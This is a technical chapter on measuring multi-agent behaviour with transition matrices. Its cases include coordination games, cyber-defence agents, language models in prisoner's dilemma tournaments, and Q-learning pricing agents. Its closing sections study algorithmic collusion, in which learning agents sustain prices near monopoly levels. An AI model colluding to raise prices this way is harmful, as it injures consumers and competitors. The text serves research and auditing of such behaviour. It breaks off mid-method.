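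Players also moved in one of two ways. In the real-time conditions, they could see each other and change course at any moment. In the simultaneous conditions, both chose a target before moving and could not change it.

Pairs can share the better target equally by taking turns, or each player can always go to their own place and rely on the random placement of the better target to even out their earnings. Both are conventions in the sense that neither player gains by departing from them alone.

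Efficiency is the share of the available money that a pair earned. Since pairs lost money only when they collided, an efficiency of 0.84 means that about 16% of rounds ended in a collision. Fairness is the number of times the less successful player got the better target, divided by the number of times the other player did. Both measures depend only on how often each outcome occurred, so they contain the same kind of information as occupancy.

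To measure stability, Hawkins and Goldstone used surprisal. The surprisal of a transition is the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare transitions have high values. The average over $N$ transitions is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \hat P(s_t,s_{t+1}).$$

This average equals the estimated entropy rate when it uses base-2 logarithms and probabilities estimated from the same play. Lower values mean more stable play.

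| Condition | Efficiency | Fairness | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, low stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Real-time, high stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Simultaneous, low stakes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, high stakes | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The two real-time groups had the same efficiency and fairness, but the high-stakes group was much more predictable from one round to the next. In the simultaneous conditions, stakes made no significant difference to stability. The article gives surprisal without a unit, so the values are more useful for comparing the four conditions with each other than with entropy rates from other studies.

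The result depends on how the states are defined. If the state is which player got the better target, turn-taking has an entropy rate of 0 bits, but a pair that always goes to the same places has a rate of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. If the state is whether a particular player went to the top or bottom target, the reverse is true. Hawkins and Goldstone calculated surprisal both ways for each pair and kept the lower value. An analyst who used only the first set of states would have mistaken always going to the same places for random play.

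Players' movements within rounds suggest why stakes mattered. Hawkins and Goldstone measured how long it took one player to give way when both headed for the better target. High-stakes pairs held out longer than low-stakes pairs in early rounds but gave way sooner in later ones. They conclude that costly conflicts pushed high-stakes pairs to settle on a convention, while low-stakes pairs could resolve each conflict as it arose.

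This explanation fits the data, but the researchers recruited participants for each condition in a separate batch, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each pair also supplied at most 59 transitions, so an individual pair's matrix is imprecise. The pattern across conditions still held when the researchers used longer histories to predict the next round.

Artificial agents can match people on efficiency and fairness without matching their stability. *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020) simulated robots playing the same game. At the start of each round, a learning algorithm chose a target based on the previous outcome, while built-in reflexes steered the robots towards rewards and away from each other.

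In real-time play, the robots' efficiency was 0.86 with low stakes and 0.88 with high stakes, and their fairness was close to the human value of 0.69. But their average surprisal was 1.17 with low stakes and 1.09 with high stakes, compared with 0.71 and 0.56 for people. Freire and colleagues chose the learning parameters to fit the human data, so the mismatch in surprisal is more informative than the close match in efficiency and fairness.

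Without the reflexes, high-stakes efficiency fell from 0.88 to 0.46, so the robots avoided many collisions by swerving during the round rather than by following a convention. Some pairs did settle into turn-taking or a pattern where the same robot always got the larger reward.

### Turn-taking in the Honey-Jar Game

In *The Coordination Gap*, Q-learning agents played the Honey-Jar Game and took turns less well than random agents. Between two and ten agents race to a jar. At each step, an agent moves forward or stays still, and two moves are enough to reach the jar. The episode ends when any agent arrives. An agent that arrives alone earns 100. If several but not all agents arrive together, each earns a small fixed amount, and if all arrive together, they earn nothing.

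The ideal is for the agents to win in rotation, so that each wins alone exactly once in every run of $n$ consecutive episodes, where $n$ is the number of agents. The paper's main measure, CALT, gives each such run the score

$$\left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2 \times \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}(n-Y_\ell)}{n(n-1)}$$

and averages the scores. Here $Y_\ell$ is the number of agents that reach the jar in episode $\ell$, $\tau$ is the total number of arrivals, and $f$ is the number of different agents that arrive at least once. The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents arrive together.

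Suppose that among three agents, B wins alone, then C wins alone, and then A and B arrive together. Three different agents make four arrivals, so the first factor is $(3/4)^2$. The second is $(2+2+1)/6$, and the score is their product, 0.47. With $n$ agents, perfect rotation scores 1, and the score is $1/n^2$ if the same agent always wins alone. With two agents and no ties, each change of winner scores 1 and each repeat scores 0.25, so the average follows from the transition matrix.

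*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports these results for agents that observe only every agent's position. Reward fairness is 1 when all agents earn the same total reward.

| Agents | Reward fairness, trained | Reward fairness, random | CALT, trained | CALT, random | Share of possible reward, trained | Share of possible reward, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
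| 2 | 0.490 | 0.972 | 0.315 | 0.486 | 0.666 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.972 | 0.134 | 0.359 | 0.517 | 0.866 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.059 | 0.243 | 0.457 | 0.727 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.402 | 0.526 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.913 | 0.016 | 0.111 | 0.409 | 0.443 |

With three or more agents, reward fairness was above 0.9, but CALT was well below the random baseline. With two agents, one agent came to win every time, which the low reward fairness shows without a measure of turn-taking.

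These scores need to be compared with the random baseline because random agents also do worse in larger groups, where they collide more often. The chance that exactly one agent reaches the jar first falls from 82% with two random agents to 19% with ten. A CALT of 0.111 therefore means something different for ten agents than for two.

Fairness can be high even when turn-taking is poor, because agents that all arrive at once earn nothing, which leaves their totals equal. But the trained agents earned less than random agents in every row of the table, so comparing rewards with a random baseline would have revealed a problem, though not its cause.

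The agents in the table also had little chance of learning to rotate. Every episode starts from the same positions, so if agents observe only positions and play greedily with frozen policies, every episode unfolds the same way and has the same winners. This kind of policy can't produce rotation, although *The Coordination Gap* describes it as possible for these agents. Agents that also observed who won the previous episode could have rotated, which makes them a fairer test. They still scored below random agents, with a CALT of 0.062 for five agents and 0.048 for ten.

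These scores are averages over the whole training run rather than measurements of frozen policies, so they mix early exploration with later behaviour. CALT rose at first, then fell below the random baseline as the agents explored less. The final policies were therefore probably worse at taking turns than the averages suggest. The experiments used a single set of learning parameters. A neural-network version of Q-learning did no better with three agents, but methods that train agents to coordinate might do better.

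### Orderly play that one-step probabilities miss

Weidele and colleagues acknowledge in their description of AutoDOViz that a transition matrix is compact partly because it discards the longer sequence of steps. As a result, regular behaviour can look random.

Papadopoulos and colleagues compare two sequences of winners, ABABABAB and ABBAABBA. In both, each agent wins four times overall and once in every successive pair of episodes. If the second pattern continues indefinitely, A and B each follow A half the time and each follow B half the time. The transition matrix is therefore the same as a fair coin's, with an entropy rate of 1 bit, although anyone who knows the last two winners can predict the next one with certainty. CALT has the same weakness with two agents, since it uses only two episodes at a time.

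Average waiting times don't reliably distinguish strict alternation from a repeated ABBA pattern. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a faster measure, Rotational Periodicity, which combines each agent's number of wins with its mean wait between wins. The strictly alternating sequence scores 1 and the ABBA sequence scores 0.89, but this difference comes only from the ends of the short recording. Over many episodes, the mean wait depends only on how often an agent wins, so both patterns would score 1. To measure rhythm, an analyst would need to look at how much the waits vary.

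Random order within a fixed cycle causes a similar difficulty. Suppose three agents take one turn each per cycle, and a fresh shuffle decides the order of every cycle. The same agent can win twice in a row only if it is last in one cycle and first in the next. One transition in three crosses from one cycle to the next, and the first winner of the new cycle matches the last winner of the old one with probability 1/3. The probability of a repeat is therefore $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$, and each of the other agents follows with probability 4/9:

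$$\hat P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/9 & 4/9 & 4/9 \\ 4/9 & 1/9 & 4/9 \\ 4/9 & 4/9 & 1/9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix shows that repeats are uncommon, but not that every agent gets one turn per cycle. In the real process, an agent never waits more than four steps between turns. If turns were generated from the matrix alone, about 8% of waits would be longer. The matrix also makes play seem less predictable than it is. It gives an entropy rate of 1.39 bits per step, while the true rate is 0.86 bits because each three-step cycle has only six possible orders.

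The Chapman-Kolmogorov check would detect the problem. The fitted matrix predicts that a winner wins again two steps later with probability 0.41, but the true frequency is 0.22. To find the guarantee, the analyst can divide the recording into blocks of three steps and count the blocks in which all three agents win. This happens in every block if the blocks line up with the cycles, but in only a third of them if they start one or two steps later. The fitted matrix doesn't include the guarantee, so it would produce about 40% wherever the blocks started.

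The guarantee would also be visible if the state recorded who has had a turn in the current cycle. The matrix would then show zero probability of anyone taking a second turn before the cycle ends.

### Separating the policy from the environment

Even when the states are Markov, you can't tell from the matrix alone why a transition is common. Since $P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a)$, different combinations of the agents' choices $\pi$ and the environment's response $T$ can produce the same probability. The table gives three reasons why A, choosing between "keep" and "release", might keep the shared machine with probability 0.98.

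| A's policy | Environment's response | Probability that A keeps it | The same probability if A chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "keep" | Takes the machine away 2% of the time, whatever A does | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "Release" 2% of the time | Always obeys | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| "Release" 20% of the time | Obeys "release" only 10% of the time, and always obeys "keep" | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In the first row, an agent choosing at random would also have long turns, so we can't infer anything about A's policy from them. In the second row, the long turns come from A's choices. In the third, A tries to give up the machine fairly often but usually fails.

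The analyst can separate the two parts by recording actions as well as states. The share of visits to $s$ in which the agents choose $a$ estimates $\pi(a \mid s)$. Among the visits in which they choose $a$, the share that lead to $s'$ estimates $T(s' \mid s,a)$. The analyst can then replace the estimated policy with a random one and recalculate $P$ to get a baseline like the last column of the table. This works only for actions that appear in the recording, unless the analyst knows the environment's rules.

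When an analyst studies one agent at a time, the environment's response includes the other agents' behaviour. An action may succeed because it is effective or because the opponent is weak, and the result can change with the opponent. In a repeated game where the state is the last joint action, the environment adds no response of its own, so the transition probabilities describe only the players' choices, such as how often they cooperate after each outcome.

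### Ineffective actions in cyber defence

Recording actions alongside transitions revealed an inefficiency in the winning entry to CAGE Challenge 2, a contest in which a learned defender protects a simulated network against attackers that follow fixed rules. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) analysed the trained defenders from two teams, Cardiffuni, which came first, and Mindrake, which came third.

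The defender loses reward at every step for each computer on which the attacker has privileged access, which gives the attacker extensive control. User-level access is more limited and doesn't reduce the defender's reward. The defender's main options are to analyse a computer, place a decoy service on it, remove an attacker with user-level access, or restore the computer completely. "Remove" carries no penalty but doesn't work against privileged access. "Restore" works against both kinds of access but carries a penalty because it disrupts the computer.

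The researchers tested each defender in 9,000 episodes, covering three attackers and three episode lengths. One attacker did nothing, and both defenders earned a perfect score against it. Against the two active attackers, Cardiffuni's defender did slightly better than Mindrake's at every episode length.

The two defenders earned similar rewards with different strategies. Mindrake's defender relied on decoys, while Cardiffuni's spent most of its time analysing computers and trying to remove attackers. The attackers still chose a similar mix of actions against both, and break-ins followed a similar pattern. Both defenders usually cleared a compromised computer within one or two steps.

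Counts of actions reveal the difference in strategy but not whether the actions worked. To find out, Claypoole and colleagues recorded the true state of each of 12 computers before and after every step. Because the defender and attacker both act within a step, the researchers could tell from these states which agent caused a change only when the two acted on different computers.

"Remove" made up about 56% of the actions of Cardiffuni's defender. The action helps only on a computer where the attacker has user-level access, and removals on such computers were only 0.26% of the defender's actions. About one removal in 200 therefore could have worked. Mindrake's defender used "Remove" much less, and removals on such computers were 0.12% of its actions.

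The problem was when the policy chose to use "Remove". When an attacker gained user-level access, the defenders often restored the computer instead. Between 65% and 70% of restorations were on computers with only user-level access, where "Remove" would have worked equally well without the penalty. The transition probabilities $T$ were favourable for "Remove" in these states, but the policy $\pi$ used it mostly in other states.

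Claypoole and colleagues call the wasted removals "especially devastating" for Cardiffuni, but its defender still earned more reward than Mindrake's. A removal carries no direct penalty, and the defender seems to have used it as a default when it had no break-in to deal with. In doing so, it gave up the chance to do something more useful, such as placing a decoy. The transition counts show that the removals were ineffective, but not how much reward a better default action would have earned. Measuring that would require changing the policy and rerunning the episodes.

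The attackers wasted actions too. Between 40% and 45% of their attempts to gain privileged access were on computers where they already had it, and about 40% of their scans for services repeated earlier ones. The defenders' quick recoveries may therefore be partly due to the attackers' inefficiency, and the same defensive policy could produce a different transition matrix against a more capable attacker.

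## Measuring responses in repeated social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if they all do so. When players repeat the game, each can respond to what the others did before. If the state is the last joint action, the transition matrix describes only these responses.

### Four rates and the transition matrix

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but each gets less when both defect than when both cooperate. Repetition changes the incentives, because a player who defects now may face retaliation later.

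The four states are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action first. A player's conditional cooperation rates are the probabilities of cooperating after each state, written $p_{CC}$, $p_{CD}$, $p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$. The estimate of $p_{CD}$, for example, is the share of rounds following CD in which the player cooperates. This rate measures forgiveness, since the opponent has just exploited the player.

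Several well-known strategies have simple rates:

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat: copy the opponent's last action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger: defect forever once the opponent defects | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeat an action that earned 3 or 5, otherwise switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

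The rates leave out the opening move, so the analyst has to report it separately.

Two players' rates determine the transition matrix if the players choose independently once they know the last outcome. Let the second player's rates be $q$. From that player's point of view, CD and DC swap places, so the matrix is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}
p_{CC}q_{CC} & p_{CC}(1-q_{CC}) & (1-p_{CC})q_{CC} & (1-p_{CC})(1-q_{CC}) \\
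p_{CD}q_{DC} & p_{CD}(1-q_{DC}) & (1-p_{CD})q_{DC} & (1-p_{CD})(1-q_{DC}) \\
p_{DC}q_{CD} & p_{DC}(1-q_{CD}) & (1-p_{DC})q_{CD} & (1-p_{DC})(1-q_{CD}) \\
p_{DD}q_{DD} & p_{DD}(1-q_{DD}) & (1-p_{DD})q_{DD} & (1-p_{DD})(1-q_{DD})
\end{pmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order CC, CD, DC, DD from the first player's point of view.

### Tit-for-tat with errors

Suppose two tit-for-tat players each do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. Their matrix is

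$$P = \begin{pmatrix}
0.9025 & 0.0475 & 0.0475 & 0.0025 \\
0.0475 & 0.0025 & 0.9025 & 0.0475 \\
0.0475 & 0.9025 & 0.0025 & 0.0475 \\
0.0025 & 0.0475 & 0.0475 & 0.9025
\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row and column of the transition matrix sums to 1, so the distribution that gives each of the four states probability 1/4 is stationary. It is the only stationary distribution because errors make every transition possible. Each player therefore averages $(3+0+5+1)/4 = 2.25$ per round, the same as when both players choose by flipping coins.

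| | Tit-for-tat with 5% errors | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of each state | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average payoff | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Probability that CC follows CC | 0.9025 | 0.25 |
| Probability that DC follows CD | 0.9025 | 0.25 |
| Mean length of a visit to CC | 10.3 rounds | 1.3 rounds |
| Entropy rate | 0.57 bits | 2 bits |

The tit-for-tat players go through long periods of cooperation, long periods of mutual defection, and feuds in which they take turns defecting. An error usually starts or ends each period. The transition matrix differs from that of random play, although the payoffs and long-run occupancies are the same.

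In a short match, occupancy would also show a difference. If both players start by cooperating, the probability that both are cooperating ten rounds later is 0.45. With an error rate of 0.1%, the first period of mutual cooperation would last about 500 rounds on average, but the long-run shares would still be a quarter each.

### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, estimated the four rates for language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran seven tournaments of five phases each. Six began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, for a total of 24 agents. Every agent played every other once per phase, and strategies with high scores per move could gain copies in the next phase, replacing copies of weaker ones.

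After each round, a match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The language models received the payoffs, this probability and the match history, and had to explain their reasoning before choosing. One tournament kept reintroducing an agent that played at random. The last tournament had four copies each of three language models, the random agent and a "Bayesian" agent, which guesses the opponent's strategy and plays the best response.

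The table gives results for the newer models. The first column of numbers covers all moves, including opening moves.

| Chance of ending | Model | All moves | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-4o mini | 0.876 | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.852 | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| 25% | GPT-4o mini | 0.871 | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
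| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.768 | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| 75% | GPT-4o mini | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.167 | no data | no data |
| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10%, random agent reintroduced | GPT-4o mini | 0.873 | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.116 |
| 10%, random agent reintroduced | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.844 | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.065 |
| 10%, three language models | GPT-4o mini | 0.957 | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
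| 10%, three language models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.925 | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| 10%, three language models | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |

In matches with a 75% chance of ending after each move, Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.171, even though Gemini almost always defected and GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated. Their scores were probably similar because they faced different opponents. GPT-4o mini died out before the third phase, while Gemini continued in a population of mostly defectors, where points were scarce.

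A simple count of cooperative moves would show that difference in behaviour but miss others. In the first 10% tournament, both models cooperated in 85% to 88% of moves and almost always continued mutual cooperation. But GPT-4o mini forgave an opponent's defection more than four times as often as Gemini.

In the last tournament, GPT-4o mini and Claude had almost identical overall cooperation rates, but Claude was much more likely to cooperate after any kind of defection. The transition matrix shows how this difference could affect a match between two copies of the same model. If one copy has just defected while the other cooperated, and their rates stay the same, the probability that both cooperate in the next round is 0.41 for Claude, 0.15 for GPT-4o mini and 0.014 for Gemini. The average time until both cooperate again is about 3 rounds for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o mini and 49 for Gemini. Matches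 in this tournament lasted only about ten rounds on average, so two Gemini agents would rarely recover from a defection.

These are predictions from the rates, not results from matches between copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Rare outcomes and changing opponents

Some rates in the table come from very few cases. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that GPT-4o mini retaliated five times after being exploited in the 75% tournament, although they describe its play there as "pure, unconditional cooperation". The five retaliations and the rate of 0.167 imply that opponents exploited it only six times and that it forgave them once. The 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from about 0.03 to 0.56.

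GPT-4o mini therefore usually retaliated when it had the chance, much as it did in longer matches, but only about a quarter of these matches reached a second round. There are no data for DC and DD because no match continued after GPT-4o mini defected. Gemini's rate of 0 after CC must also come from few cases, since Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves.

The rates also depend on the opponents. When the tournament kept reintroducing a random agent, Gemini's rate after CD rose from 0.034 to 0.110. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini learned to forgive random defections. However, their population counts over the five phases total six random agents in both this tournament and the ordinary one, while the total for Bayesian agents was 15 here and 24 in the ordinary one.

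A change in the mix of opponents can alter a pooled forgiveness rate even if the model responds to each type of opponent as before. Suppose a model forgives 2% of defections by Bayesian agents and 20% of those by other agents. If Bayesian agents' share of the defections falls from 90% to 50%, the pooled rate rises from 3.8% to 11%. The analyst needs a separate rate for each type of opponent to distinguish this effect from a change in the model's behaviour.

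Scripted opponents make models easier to compare. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen scripted strategies, so every model faces the same set. The models may still reach different outcomes, because strategies like tit-for-tat respond to what the model does. An opponent that always cooperates never produces CD or DD, the outcomes in which the opponent defects.

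*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) instead uses opponents that cooperate at random with a chosen probability, whatever the model does. The older models in that study cooperated at first but mostly defected when conditions discouraged cooperation, a pattern the paper compares to grim trigger.

Researchers can also change the opponent during play. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games with either the same opponent throughout or a changing one. A model should play differently in these two conditions if it responds to a particular partner's past behaviour, but not if it follows a fixed pattern. The prompts call the actions "Blue" and "Yellow", which makes the model less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

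Behaviour can also depend on how long the game is likely to last. In earlier experiments discussed in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), the chance of another round barely affected language models' cooperation, although it strongly affects people's. In the tournaments, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 85% to 2% as the expected length of matches decreased.

### When the last round is not enough

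The four rates fully describe a strategy only if it depends on the last round alone. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) includes a strategy called 2-step copy, which repeats the opponent's action from two rounds ago. Against an opponent that flips a coin, 2-step copy cooperates half the time after every outcome, so its four rates are the same as the opponent's, even though its next action is fully predictable from the last two rounds.

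Suppose a strategy copies its opponent's action from two rounds earlier. Against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, it matches the opponent's action in every round from the third round on. It then always defects after mutual cooperation (CC) and always cooperates after mutual defection (DD). An analyst looking only at these rates might conclude that it rewards defection and punishes cooperation.

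The four rates are enough to describe grim trigger if it never makes errors, even though it responds to a defection at any point in the match. This is because its own last action shows whether the opponent had defected in any earlier round. If it sometimes defects by accident, the four rates are not enough, because the outcome DC can follow either an accident or an earlier defection by the opponent, and its next action depends on which.

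Language models can use longer histories too. In one explanation from the tournaments, an OpenAI model counted its opponent's cooperative moves and defections over ten rounds and mentioned that the last five had all been defections. The explanation might not reflect what determined its choice. Splitting each rate by the outcome two rounds ago would test whether the model's choices depend on more than the last round, but it would require estimating 16 rates instead of four.

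### Mechanisms that support cooperation

Conditional rates can also help explain why some ways of encouraging cooperation work better than others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas with different rules for interaction. In the table, a payoff of 0 is what players earn if everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

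| Mechanism | What it adds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; players meet once | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see the last three rounds | 0.587 |
| Basic reputation | Partners change, but players see their partners' recent rounds | 0.321 |
| Extended reputation | Players also see the records of their partners' earlier partners | 0.227 |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a public plan act for them | 0.695 |
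| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 |

Reputation sustained less cooperation than repetition, although in theory both can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues measured how often models cooperated after each action by the other player. In the reputation games, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected. But they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history yet, so a good reputation brought little reward.

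This measure ignores the model's own last action, so it combines CC with DC and CD with DD, which can hide important differences. In the first 10% tournament, GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate after an opponent cooperated was 0.992 if the model had also cooperated, but 0.333 if the model had defected. In the reputation games, some of the low cooperation with past cooperators could also come from models that had just defected.

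The models in *CoopEval* output a probability for each action, and a program then draws the action. An analyst could average these probabilities separately for each preceding outcome. This would remove the randomness of the draw, though rare outcomes would still provide few cases.

### Strategies for hundreds of agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write their strategies as computer programs. They could run each program on any history, which avoided the problem of rare outcomes. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games.

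Players see only how many others cooperated in each round. In a four-player game, this number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are $4^t$ possible histories after $t$ rounds. For a seven-round game, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{6}4^t = 5{,}461.$$

Willis and colleagues measured each strategy's cooperation rate after each of these histories. They averaged over 30 runs per history because some strategies act randomly or respond to their own earlier actions.

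This method covers every possible history but weights them all equally, however unlikely they are in play. Three quarters of the histories lead up to the final round, so behaviour in that round dominates the average. In a public goods game, where players can contribute to a shared fund that doubles in value, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated 14% of the time on this measure and GPT's 9%. Yet groups of Gemini's selfish strategies achieved good total payoffs, while GPT's came close to the lowest possible total. Gemini's strategies cooperated much more often in every round except the last. Predicting payoffs requires knowing which histories occur, as well as how the strategies respond to them.

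The choice of state also depends on the game. In another game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows if they leave enough of it. The models' strategies responded mainly to the amount left, so rates conditioned only on the last round's actions would leave out the main influence on behaviour.

Results for small groups may not apply to large ones. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and strategy type that more successful users had. The table shows where the groups' total payoffs fell between the lowest and highest possible totals.

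| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in the larger groups.

### Similar cooperation levels, different responses

Language models can roughly reproduce how much people cooperate without responding to others as people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat an earlier experiment in which people played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and chose a version of Llama 4 because its cooperation level was closest to the human one, so the overall similarity is partly a result of this choice.

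In one network, 625 players each had about four neighbours. People cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and Llama 4 agents in 29.1%. In both groups, cooperation fell early on and then levelled off. The Llama 4 agents were much more alike than the people, with a standard deviation between individuals of 0.069 compared with 0.170.

The researchers then measured how a player's probability of cooperating depended on the player's own last action and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. With four neighbours, this gives ten states. The model's rates typically differed from the human rates by 0.397 after the player had cooperated and by 0.237 after the player had defected. By comparison, the overall cooperation levels in a given round typically differed by 0.098. After defecting, the model's agents were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

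Differences between individuals could account for part of this gap. If some people cooperate more than others regardless of what happens, those who cooperated last time are more likely to do so again. Given the human mean and standard deviation, this effect would raise the average cooperation rate after cooperation from 0.368 to at most about 0.45, which is too small an increase to explain a typical difference of nearly 0.4.

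Replacing 20% of the agents with random ones reduced the difference after cooperation from 0.397 to 0.255. The researchers conclude that adding noise makes the group look more human in some respects but does not reproduce how people decide.

### Action chains in free interaction

The same approach can describe agents that aren't playing a game. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, fifty agents with different personas and no assigned goal communicate through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The researchers ran this world ten times and estimated how often each type of action, such as reading a message or writing to memory, was followed by each of the others.

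Their minimum of 20 visits per action excludes the least reliable estimates and would have excluded GPT-4o mini's six cases in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers also estimated the matrix separately for each world, which shows whether a common transition recurs across worlds or comes mostly from one run. Their diagrams leave out most transitions below 7.5%, so a transition without an arrow may still have occurred.

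These matrices describe one agent's actions at a time and don't show how it responds to others. A second Markov chain measures this by tracking each pair of agents through four states: no contact yet, recent contact, sustained contact, and silence after earlier contact. Contact counted as sustained after seven consecutive hours. A pair in recent contact fell silent the next hour with probability 0.565 and reached sustained contact with probability 0.042. Sustained contact continued with probability 0.814, and silent pairs resumed contact with probability 0.014.

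The longer a pair had been in contact, the more likely they were to stay in contact, until the probability levelled off at about 0.9 after seven hours. The states therefore include the length of contact. The "recent contact" state still combines pairs in their first hour with pairs in their sixth, so predictions several hours ahead may be wrong.

The researchers also varied the seven-hour threshold. Raising it from four hours to ten reduced the hourly probability of moving from recent to sustained contact from 0.090 to 0.028, but the probability that sustained contact continued rose only from 0.76 to 0.84. The choice of threshold therefore affects the estimate of how often sustained contact begins more than the finding that it tends to last.

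## Testing explanations on unvisited states and new partners

A recording of frozen policies covers only the states that play reaches. That is enough to describe what the agents do, but some explanations depend on what would happen in other states. For example, two companies may keep their prices high because each would respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. If neither ever cuts its price, we can't test this explanation from the recording, because the transition matrix has no data in the rows for states that follow a price cut.

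An analyst can test such explanations by starting frozen policies in states they don't normally reach, or by giving agents new partners. Researchers have run these tests on very similar pricing algorithms, for example, and still disagree about why prices stay high.

### A market with two learning agents

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a duopoly, a market with two sellers. In each period, both firms choose a price at the same time. Firm $i$ sells

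$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

and earns $(p_i-1)q_i$, since each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms met only once, the competitive (Nash) price would be about 1.47, because neither firm could then gain by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

Each of the two firms has a Q-learning agent that sets its price, choosing from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are $15^2 = 225$ states. Each agent keeps a table of 3,375 estimated values, one for every price in every state. It explores by choosing random prices, less often as training continues. Training stops when neither agent's highest-valued price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods.

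The collusion index measures how far the outcome is from competition:

$$\text{index} = \frac{x - x^N}{x^M - x^N},$$

where $x$ is the observed value, $x^N$ the competitive value and $x^M$ the monopoly value. Calvano and colleagues use average profit for $x$, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use average price. The two versions give different numbers. If both firms charge a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, the price index is 0.5 but the profit index is about 0.7.

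In 1,000 training runs, the agents of Calvano and colleagues reached an average profit index of 0.85.

### Attractors and basins

If $g_1(s)$ and $g_2(s)$ are the prices that two greedy agents choose in state $s$, the next state is always

$$f(s) = (g_1(s),\, g_2(s)).$$

Every row of the transition matrix therefore contains a single 1, and the analyst can read the whole matrix from the agents' tables without simulating play. The matrix can be drawn as a diagram with a node for each state and an arrow from each state to the next. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) calls this diagram a strategy graph, and other researchers call it a response graph.

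Because the number of states is finite, play must eventually come back to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. This cycle, which may be a single state, is an attractor. Its basin contains all the starting states that lead to it. The analyst can find every attractor and basin as follows:

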